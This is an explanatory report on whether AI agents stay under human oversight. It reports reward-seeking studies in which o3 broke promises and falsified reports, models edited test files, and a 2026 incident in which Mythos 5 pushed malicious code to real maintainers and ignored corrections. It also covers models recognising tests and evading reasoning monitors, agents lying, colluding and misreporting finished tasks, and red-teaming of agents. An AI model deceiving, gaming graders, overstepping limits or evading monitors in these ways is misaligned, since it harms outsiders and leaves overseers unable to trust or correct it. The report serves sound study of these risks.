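The experiment also partly tests whether more detailed feedback helps. El and Zou classify rejection fine-tuning as feedback on outcomes and text feedback as feedback on the process. Text feedback made the messages somewhat more persuasive on average, but it led to more harm than rejection fine-tuning in six of ten comparisons, less in three and the same amount in one.

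The comments came from the same simulated customers who couldn't check the claims, so this result is weaker evidence against step-by-step feedback than it seems. The customers could explain in more detail why a pitch appealed to them, which helped the model write appealing pitches. In the mathematics experiments of Lightman and colleagues, by contrast, the people marking each step could tell whether it was right. A purchasing manager who reads her agent's reasons for an order, like the simulated customers, can't check them unless she can compare them with the supplier's records.

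A fairer test would train two copies of an agent on the same business task, rewarding one based on profit and the other based on the judgments of reviewers who can see the records. It would then have to measure what each copy does when nobody is checking.

### Teaching a model what its grader wants

A model that misbehaves after training may have picked up a bad habit, or it may have learned to work out what its grader (the person or program that scores its work) rewards. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) uses "reward-hacking" for unintended behaviour that earns high reward, and "reward-seeking" for reasoning about what would earn reward and acting on it. A model can do either without the other. For example, a reward-seeking model might be able to rig the tests of its code but decide against it because a grader would probably notice, in which case its output would look exactly like an honest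 model's.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI used four versions of o3 saved at different stages of a single reinforcement learning run. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training.

The researchers taught copies of each version about the grader's preferences by training them on thousands of invented memos, news articles and academic papers. If the preferences had been in the prompt, a capable model might not have believed them, or might have recognised a test. One copy learned from the documents that the grader rewards a certain coding style and that users prefer the opposite, while another copy learned the reverse. The styles were harmless, such as single or double quotation marks.

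The measure of reward-seeking is the difference between the two copies:

$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

$R$ is how often a copy uses style $f$. In the first term, the copy believes that the grader $G$ rewards $f$ and that the other party $D$ prefers the opposite; in the second, it believes the reverse. The gap is positive if the model follows the grader, negative if it follows the other party, and about zero if it ignores both. The two preferences must conflict because a model that learned only the grader's taste might assume that users share it.

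The researchers set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law, and set these three against one another. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour over each of the three grew between the earliest and latest versions of o3. The gaps among those three changed much less. The growth in the grader's favour was clear on short Python problems and on a test about keeping a promise, but smaller and less certain on two other tests the paper examines closely.

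The most striking result also came from the promise test, in which a supervisor asks the model to promise not to use a file-editing tool that it needs to finish its task. This time, one copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finished tasks while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards finished tasks | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
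|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. It was also much larger for the late version in a second test, where the model suffers bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator. This fits Cotra's prediction that training would favour what scores well over what people intended, although neither test involved an attempt to escape human control.

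The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. Further training had made its behaviour depend more on the grader, which is good if the grader can recognise dishonesty but bad if the grader only checks whether the work is finished. The late version broke its promise about 87% of the time even before it had seen any of the invented documents, so it may already have assumed that finishing the task was what counted.

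More direct evidence about broad feedback comes from two models that the safety group Redwood Research trained to write code. The training rewarded any solution that passed the tests, without supervision of how the models got there, and both learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues then tested the models on a harmless choice between two ways of writing a list. The average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points for the model based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, up from 33 for the original, and 15 for the one based on Kimi K2.5, up from 2. Rewarding results alone seems to have made both models more inclined to favour their grader in general. But no comparison group was trained with feedback on each step, so the experiment can't show whether such feedback would have prevented this.

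The researchers also tested their method on models they had trained to please a particular party, and it usually identified that party correctly. The exception was a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. The researchers acknowledge that training on invented documents may change a model in other ways, and that most of their tasks were short programming exercises. The o3 results also come from a single training run.

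Reinforcement learning may not always produce reward-seeking. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. This is some evidence that the effect isn't universal, but it comes from a course project, and Højmark and colleagues warn that a negative result on a new model could simply mean that the documents didn't work well.

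### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

The variety of the tasks may be one answer. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) argues that training favours a pattern of thought to the extent that the pattern leads to behaviour that gets it selected. A pattern that helps with many tasks has more opportunities to be selected.

If a developer runs 10,000 training attempts on the same video game, a trick that works only in that game can earn reward 10,000 times. If the developer spreads the attempts evenly over 100 kinds of task, a trick that works for only one kind can earn reward just 100 times. But a strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that could still earn reward in all 10,000 attempts.

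Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The paper predicts that with a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, including reward-seeking.

A separate toy model, *Physics of RL*, leads to a similar hypothesis. Reward-seeking can take over even if it is very rare at first, provided the training is varied enough. The boundary is roughly a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, which means that the variety needed, $D^*$, follows a power law:

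$$D^* \approx c\,p^{-k}$$

Here $p$ is the probability, before training, that the model reasons about reward, and $c$ and $k$ are constants. If $k$ were 1, for example, and such reasoning became ten times rarer, the variety needed for reward-seeking to prevail would grow only tenfold. A developer who removed most of the reward-seeking from a model might therefore see it return in a later, broader round of training.

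One reader of the toy model thought it mainly depended on reward-seeking transferring between tasks more easily than the AI can learn the skills for each one. Another pointed out that arithmetic also transfers well and isn't reward-seeking. Training on varied tasks should therefore favour many general skills, possibly including a habit of reading instructions carefully and following them. Variety becomes a problem when rewards are easier to earn by studying the grader than by doing the work. Developers can't easily avoid it, because they want agents that can handle many kinds of job.

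Good conduct can spread between tasks too. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward models for traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction, and found broad improvements on alignment tests. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reproduced the main results with the open model GPT-OSS-20B. The model's conduct improved in subjects outside its training, and it became more resistant to prompts to adopt a bad persona. The effect was much weaker in two other models, which the paper attributes mainly to the quality of the training data and to newer models having less room for improvement.

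Reinforcement learning can therefore improve a model's conduct if the reward measures conduct.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it too eager to please. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. Around 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

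OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces ChatGPT's flattery partly to user ratings. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers to the rewards used in training. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to like answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this change and several others, each of which had looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept flattery in check.

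Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured flattery. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the test results and users' responses and released it, a decision it later called wrong.

OpenAI corrected the problem quickly. It began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then added tests for flattery to its release process and committed to blocking releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the measurements look good.

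Ratings from real users helped push a model in a direction its developer didn't want, and the developer noticed and reversed the change within a week. The circumstances were unusually favourable. ChatGPT's users read its answers themselves, so they could see the flattery, whereas the appliance company might not notice its agent's weaker motors for more than a year. A single company controlled the model and still had the old version, although restoring it couldn't undo what people had already done on the model's advice.

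## Whether laboratory tests predict behaviour outside

OpenAI missed GPT-4o's flattery because none of its release tests measured it. Even a test that measures the right behaviour can give the wrong answer, because a model may behave differently once it is deployed. Researchers seldom have evidence of the same behaviour in both settings. They got some by accident in July 2026, when agents that were supposed to attack a simulated network attacked real people instead.

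### The July 2026 incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, measured how well agents could break into computer systems. Each agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network.

UK AISI deliberately made the test conditions permissive, according to its *Incident Report*. It gave the agents open internet access, as a human attacker would have, and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. It didn't tell the agents to leave outsiders alone, because this had seemed unnecessary for models with alignment training, and it hadn't built real-time monitoring. Some task descriptions mistakenly prohibited the intended solution. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried the prohibited solution in seven of its ten runs with that mistake, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious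 Code* (2026). But agents also misbehaved in some runs where the instructions were correct.

In ten of 122 attempts by seven models, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 attempts. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and used what it had left behind.

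The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm in the real world. It acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being vigilant. Its staff noticed the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began, when general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. They stopped every run within an hour.

None of the agents broke out of a secure environment, and no ordinary customer can use these models with the same settings. The institute therefore warns against assuming that the conduct would be as common elsewhere, and it saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. But at least one milder case has occurred outside testing. Anthropic describes an autonomous agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. When the maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack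 on him to make him change his mind.

### Telling the model that the target was real

During the test, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If this was an honest mistake, better information should have prevented it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the incident.

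An agent can only take in a limited amount of text at once, so on a long task it periodically replaces its full history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and removed wording that described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the internet was real. Mythos 5 continued from the edited summary, while another AI model made up the responses to its actions so that nothing reached the outside world. The researchers also asked Mythos 5 directly about the maintainer.

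Telling Mythos 5 that its target was real changed its answers but had no visible effect on its actions. After about four such clarifications, it would usually answer that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Even with all 16, it still continued the attack, or prepared to, in all 25 replays. If the true rate were below about 89%, that result would have less than a 5% chance of occurring.

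An explicit order worked much better. When the researchers added a section telling Mythos 5 not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 replays. They still found this concerning, and a company would be unlikely to keep an employee who ignored such an order 12% of the time. But the fall from 25 to 3 suggests that a rule can restrain a model when the facts behind the rule do not. People can write rules only for harms they have thought of, though, and the institute had not expected its agents to attack strangers.

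Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for believing the maintainer was simulated. It argued that the designers of a legitimate exercise would never send it after a real stranger, so this stranger couldn't be real. Sometimes it treated dates in 2026 as a sign of a fake world, although it had come into use in June 2026. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and all of them supported the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue. Less capable Anthropic models made fewer such errors, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

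The researchers call this "motivated reasoning". They suspect that training favoured reasoning that reached whatever conclusion let the model finish the task, which would be closely related to reward-seeking. Their evidence for this cause is indirect, because they didn't have the details of Anthropic's training. Such reasoning makes oversight harder regardless. In one of Anthropic's own incidents, a monitor that read the model's reasoning afterwards would probably not have raised an alarm, because the reasoning made the actions look acceptable.

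Other models had the same gap between words and actions. Six of the seven in the main comparison often continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. The gap depended partly on the wording of the question, and only three models showed it clearly when asked simply whether the maintainer was real. Interviewing a model is an easy way to test it, but these interviews were a poor guide to what the models did halfway through a difficult task.

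### Models that recognise a test

To test whether the incident was a fluke, the institute ran eight models through 100 similar simulated scenarios. Järviniemi and colleagues report how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the reason it most often gave when it did not.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
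| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic rated its behaviour in tests as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's, and noted that it sometimes took reckless actions to achieve a user's goals. In these scenarios, Mythos 5 attacked more than seven times as often as Opus 4.8. Part of the difference may be artificial, because Opus 4.8 ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs and might have gone further with more. The earlier tests detected the tendency but gave little idea of how strong it would be in this kind of work.

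Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both have a zero in the table, but Opus 5.5 held back mostly because the attack was wrong, and GPT-5.5 mostly because it was difficult. A more capable model that held back for the same reasons as GPT-5.5 might have attacked, and OpenAI's next two models in the table did attack more often.

These figures can be too high or too low if a model recognises that it is in a test. A model that believes everything around it is fake may do things it would never do to real people. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the responses it was getting were fabricated, so 32% may overestimate what it would do on the real internet. But a model that realises researchers are testing its conduct may behave better than usual. Mythos 5 suggested in only 2% of runs that its conduct might be under test. Anthropic's newer models suggested this much more often, and models generally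 didn't attack in the runs where they did.

A simple calculation shows how much this second effect could hide. Suppose a model recognises a share $w$ of its tests and behaves perfectly in all of those. If it misbehaves in a share $m$ of all tests, its rate of misbehaviour when it doesn't suspect a test is

$$r = \frac{m}{1-w}.$$

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of tests, and only in tests it does not recognise as tests. If it recognises 90% of them, it misbehaves in 10% of the rest. If it recognises 98%, it misbehaves in 50% of the rest. A low score from a model that nearly always recognises tests is therefore compatible with almost any rate of misbehaviour at work.

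Anthropic and the institute draw different conclusions from the newer models' better results. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that improved training may have helped, while the institute can't rule out that the models were careful because they knew they were in a test. Both explanations could be partly right. The improvement was much smaller in Anthropic's own simulations, where Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for its predecessor, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The institute's figures for the same two models are 0.3% and 60%. These results don't contradict each other, because the two sets of simulations counted different things. The newer model did better in both, but someone deciding whether to deploy it would have little idea how often it misbehaves.

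Models can also mistake the real world for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four other cases in which Claude models broke into real systems. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. OpenAI has found signs that models mistook real work for a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model says that nothing around it is real.

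The problem appears to be growing. According to OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra (the document describing its tests of the model), Astra showed more signs of detecting that it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than expected.

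### What a cheating rate can tell a buyer

In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares how often agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

These differences are large enough to matter to a company choosing an agent, even one that has already decided to buy from Google. They are a much weaker guide to how often an agent would cheat in real work, which also depends on how often the work offers an opportunity. Suppose the appliance company's purchasing agent handles 60,000 orders a quarter, and one in 200 gives it a chance to cheat like those in the tests. An agent that takes half of these chances would place 150 bad orders a quarter, while one that takes 0.8% of them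 would place two or three. If such chances were ten times as common, both numbers would be ten times as high. The company could estimate how often they arise from its own records, but Gray Swan can't do that for every customer.

Even the ranking may not hold outside the tests if some models recognise tests more readily than others. The model that cheated least is also one of those showing growing signs of recognising tests. Its score may still be right, but a company would be wise to check a sample of its real orders too.

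Real work also lasts longer than most tests and involves more outside systems. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before it deployed agents based on its earlier model Claude Mythos Preview more widely inside the company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most worrying behaviour still appeared only later, during monitored internal use. Long tasks on a network are hard to reproduce in a single day. This case is probably the most direct evidence that good laboratory tests can miss what a model does in real work.

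### AI companies as places of deployment

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) predicted that the most advanced AI systems would first be used inside the companies developing them, and that some might never be released. According to thezvi's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic now has a model that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and intended only for internal use. The commentary also lists an instance in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions.

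AI companies use AI extensively in their own work. Stix and colleagues cited Google's use of AI to write more than a quarter of its new code as an early sign. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that code per engineer per day was over 45 times the 2024 level. An engineer who had just enough time to read all of their own code in 2024 would now get through about 2% of their code in the same hours. Engineers now spend more of their time reviewing, and AI can help them, but neither makes people read 45 times as fast.

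Anthropic also estimates that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic bases this estimate partly on ratings from its own Claude models.

Outsiders can see only part of the evidence on how fast models are improving. METR had access to internal data for its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative because it said the evidence could help other developers speed up. Faster progress also leaves people less time to learn how one model behaves before the next is released.

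Simulations of this internal work have been more reassuring. UK AISI found no model that sabotaged research unprompted. When it placed models in the middle of sabotage, Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 never did. But these tests measure whether agents work against their employer, and Mythos 5 caused trouble in July by trying too hard to finish its task.

Companies can still pause AI development, at least for a while. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. It then resumed without live internet access in frontier training, and has since described a central system for halting jobs. The pause is good evidence that OpenAI could stop developing new models for eleven days, but we can't infer from it how the company would cope without the agents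 its staff already use.

### How routine work can weaken controls

Control inside an AI company could also erode without any agent misbehaving. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, using methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They used published safety policies, regulations and research to model a generic company whose coding agents can change its software.

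One weakness is delay, because the model includes monitoring that takes about 30 minutes to respond. An agent that acts every ten seconds can take 180 actions in that time, so a correct order to stop may arrive too late.

Reviewers also judge changes one at a time. Many companies keep a list of commands that agents may run without asking. Suppose staff add one harmless command a week because approval requests are slowing everyone down. After a year there are 52 new commands and 1,326 possible pairs of them, and nobody has considered what an agent could do with each pair. In the public documents, Carlucci and colleagues found no named person or team responsible for the overall effect of such changes. They found somebody with the authority to expand an AI system's deployment, but nobody with matching authority to reduce it.

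They also argue that ordinary variation in daily work can gradually make safeguards less accurate and less independent of one another. For example, a busy team might let the same model write code and summarise it for the reviewer, who then has one source of information instead of two.

The analysis identifies ways control could erode but doesn't measure whether it has. A company may have someone in charge of these decisions without saying so publicly. The analysis also notes that other analysts could reasonably draw up a different list of hazards from the same documents.

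The laboratory and the outside world therefore differ in degree. In Cotra's story, Alex leaves a well-supervised laboratory for a world where people understand little of its work. In practice, many agents already do real work inside the laboratory, some of it to build their successors, so oversight could start to loosen before customers use a model.

AI companies have advantages that an appliance maker lacks, including experts who can judge the work and complete records of what the agents did. But someone still has to search the right records. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude might have reached the internet during a cybersecurity test, and found three break-ins. In August it found a fourth in transcripts the search had missed, then scanned 481 million transcripts, chosen more broadly, without finding another as serious. The fourth break-in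 had happened in January and gone unnoticed for about seven months.

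## Many fast systems at once: simulated markets and real ones

Anthropic could search 481 million transcripts because it held all of them. When one company's purchasing agent bargains with another company's sales agent, each company has only its own half of the record, and neither can stop both agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that interactions between agents can produce failures that no single organisation's controls can address.

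Large numbers of agents can cause problems even if each one behaves well. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, give the example of job applications. As applying gets easier, each applicant sensibly applies for more jobs, and many firms now report several times as many applications as in earlier years. A recruiter with five times the applications and the same hours can give each one only a fifth of the attention, and the applicants may end up no better off. The same reduction in effort could also help people, since an agent can compare far more offers than a person has time to read.

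### A simulated year in business

Andon Labs, a company that tests how well AI agents run businesses, began with a simulated vending machine. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) describes early results in which the better models made money in most runs. But every model had some runs in which it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in a loop from which it rarely recovered.

The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, gives an agent $500 and one simulated year to run a vending machine. The agent finds suppliers online, bargains with them by email, restocks the machine and sets prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The instructions tell the agent that its employer won't help and that only its final bank balance counts. The balance is a very broad measure of success,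 but here it is only a goal in the instructions and isn't used to train the model.

Agents have become much better at running a simulated vending business. Grok 4.3 averaged $35 and Grok 4.7 averaged $10,537, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). By mid-November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had reached $16,484, as the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026).

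Andon Labs also looks at how the agents make their money. It counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

| Model | Average balance after a year alone | Conduct Andon Labs reports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for |
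| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its competitive games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, and made hiding duplicate shipments a written policy |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected price-fixing about 30 times |

In one run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the reduced amounts. In another, it was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, and the supplier matched that price. The same model never tried to deliver malicious code in UK AISI's simulated scenarios, so good conduct in one kind of test is weak evidence of honesty in another.

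An agent doesn't have to lie to do well, since Astra, the most profitable model in the table, was honest. But an owner who looks only at profit would have little reason to prefer it to Sol. A simulated year costs $810 in computing fees with Astra and $104 with Sol. After those fees, Astra earns $14,705 and Sol earns $14,324, a difference of less than 3% that could easily be chance.

### Rival agents that agree on prices

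In a competitive version called the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They can undercut one another, trade, or make deals by email, but each is scored on its own balance.

The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026), drawing on a TechCrunch story, describes a July 2026 game between Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*. All three were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, the others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus matched the new price, Sol complained to the agents' "management" and demanded that it fine or disqualify Opus. Management answered every message by saying that it had received the report and might or might not act, but it never acted.

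If the three machines share 300 sales a week at the agreed price, each earns 100 × $0.65, or $65. A machine that charges a cent less takes every customer and earns 300 × $0.64, or $192, until the others respond. Once they all charge $2.14, each earns $64. Agreements like this tend to break down because every member gains by cheating, and the breakdown protects customers without anyone supervising the agents. Here it didn't protect them much, since the new price was still 43% above cost.

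Customers would be worse off if the agents learned to enforce their agreements. In *Vending-Bench*, a talk with the same title as the earlier paper, Petersson (2026) lists cases in which agents threatened rivals with a price war to keep prices fixed. Claude Fable 5 also planned to make a competitor dependent on supplies it controlled. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, it was the only model to start price-fixing when it competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

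Newer models haven't always behaved worse. When Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 played four games against each other in September, none of them colluded. They ended with an average of about $8,850, compared with $11,400 when each ran a machine alone, which is roughly the drop expected from competition. Opus 5.5's refusals show that a model can turn down a profitable cartel even when its instructions mention only money. It is harder to know whether it would refuse in a real market.

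These results are hard to interpret because some models recognise the simulation. Fable 5 considered skipping a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". Fable 5.2 remembered details of the benchmark from a research paper and suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap. It placed only small orders, paid about 40% more than it needed to, and finished twelfth with $9,628. Recognising a test may therefore also make an agent worse at business, though Andon Labs thinks this caution explains only part of the poor result.

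### Agents that run real shops

Andon Labs has also given agents real businesses, with much less impressive results. A Claude agent ran a shop in San Francisco, where it advertised jobs, interviewed candidates by phone and hired staff. By late June 2026 the shop had made 512 sales worth $17,194, and the agent had used $15,744 of computing, or 92 cents for every dollar of sales. The bank balance had fallen from about $100,000 to $66,612, partly because of rent.

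Gemini 3.1 Pro ran a café in Stockholm. In about two months it spent $15,000 with suppliers and took in $9,000. When a customer claimed to have a 99% discount, the agent explained how to ask a barista to apply it. Andon Labs noticed the losses in the accounts and replaced Gemini with GPT-5.5. The café then did somewhat better, but newspaper publicity had brought unusual demand when it opened, so this isn't a fair comparison of the two models.

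In a newer contest, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents invent their own businesses and compete for real profit. One business that prints funeral programmes had made two sales and lost $503, and a Santa-themed business had made four sales and lost $177.

These are small, unusual businesses, and their failures don't show how well agents would handle routine purchasing. But they suggest that agents are further from running a company by themselves than simulated profits would imply. People also had no trouble regaining control. One owner could see the accounts and change the model, and no other business depended on the café.

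### Six agents and twenty researchers

*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes an experiment in February 2026 in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to mislead and break six AI agents. Four agents ran on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own computer, a memory that lasted between conversations, and access to email and the chat service Discord. Each had an owner, but other people and agents could also talk to it.

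The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches and wrote up eleven cases. Agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, revealed sensitive information and passed unsafe practices to one another. In several cases an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the computer showed it hadn't, so a log of agents' own reports would have misled anyone who relied on it.

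In the first case, a researcher gave an agent called Ash a fictional password and asked it to keep the password secret from Ash's owner. She then asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, and after she kept pressing, it offered to reset the whole email account, which she approved twice. Ash lost access to its mail after the reset, and there was no reliable check that the password was gone. Ash asked for approval before taking a drastic step, as a cautious agent should, but the researcher had no right to give it.

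Some of the researchers' attacks failed, and the study labels four of the sixteen cases in its timeline defensive. The agents also showed surprisingly little initiative and usually asked their owners for detailed instructions, even after being told to act alone. Many of their mistakes were mundane. One agent, told to check its email and respond when appropriate, kept answering the same messages because nobody had told it when to stop. Its owner needed several days to refine the instruction.

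Shapira and colleagues set out to find weaknesses, so their study doesn't measure how common those weaknesses are. They gave the agents unrestricted control of their computers and ignored OpenClaw's security advice against letting untrusted people talk to agents built with that software. But a purchasing agent has to read messages from strangers to do its job, so its owner can only limit what it does in response.

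### How software can raise prices without an agreement

The cartels in the Arena left a trail of emails, but pricing software can keep prices high without exchanging any messages, which is much harder for people to notice.

In 2024 the economists Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had agents based on GPT-4 repeatedly set prices in a simulated market. The agents couldn't communicate, and their instructions didn't mention collusion, but they still settled on prices above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how high prices went. For example, prices were lower when the researchers told the agents that undercutting a rival usually brings in more sales. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the result matters because a manager who lets agents set prices could raise them without meaning to.

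The best-known evidence from a real market concerns German petrol stations, which began to adopt pricing software widely in 2017. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu studied the stations' margins, the difference between the price of fuel and its cost. They had no list of the stations that used the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in pricing behaviour, such as much more frequent price changes. In the 2020 version of their study, adoption raised margins by 9% on average, but only at stations with competitors nearby. In places with exactly two stations, margins rose by 28% if both adopted the software and didn't change if only one did.

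This pattern helps rule out the simpler explanation that the software was just better at judging demand, since a station without competitors should then have gained too. The increase also took about a year to appear after both stations had adopted the software, which suggests that the programs gradually learned not to compete hard.

Speed may explain why both stations had to use the software. Suppose each sells 500 litres an hour and earns 10 cents a litre, or €50 an hour. If one cuts its price by a cent and takes all the customers, it earns €90 an hour until the other matches the cut, and then both earn €45. If the rival takes ten hours to respond, the first station gains €400, and the lower price would have to last another 80 hours to cancel that gain. If the rival's software responds in 15 minutes, the first station gains only €10, which is gone after two hours. A station therefore has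 little reason to undercut a fast rival, but undercutting a slow one is still worthwhile, so competition survives if only one station has the software.

Speed doesn't automatically favour the agents over the public, because it would also help the ten appliance makers enforce a pact to keep their human buyers.

Drivers could not have seen this from the price at one pump. Economists detected it about three years after the software spread, and only because German law requires stations to report every price change to a public authority. There was also no obvious way to reverse it, because competition law generally prohibits agreements between companies, and two programs may learn to react to each other without making one.

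### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices, already down more than 4% that day, fell another 5% to 6% within minutes and then recovered almost as fast. That September, the two federal market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a joint report on the crash.

According to the regulators, a large investor started a program at 2.32 p.m. to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The contracts tracked the S&P 500 share index. The program aimed to account for 9% of the trading volume in the previous minute, whatever the price. Volume was a poor proxy that afternoon for how easily the market could absorb the sales. High-speed trading firms bought some of the contracts and began passing them back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined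 holdings by only about 200. The selling program responded to the high volume by selling faster.

At 2.45 p.m. the futures exchange automatically stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers returned and the price began to recover. No person could have noticed the problem, understood it and acted in so little time. People had made the important decision in advance, when they wrote the rule for the halt.

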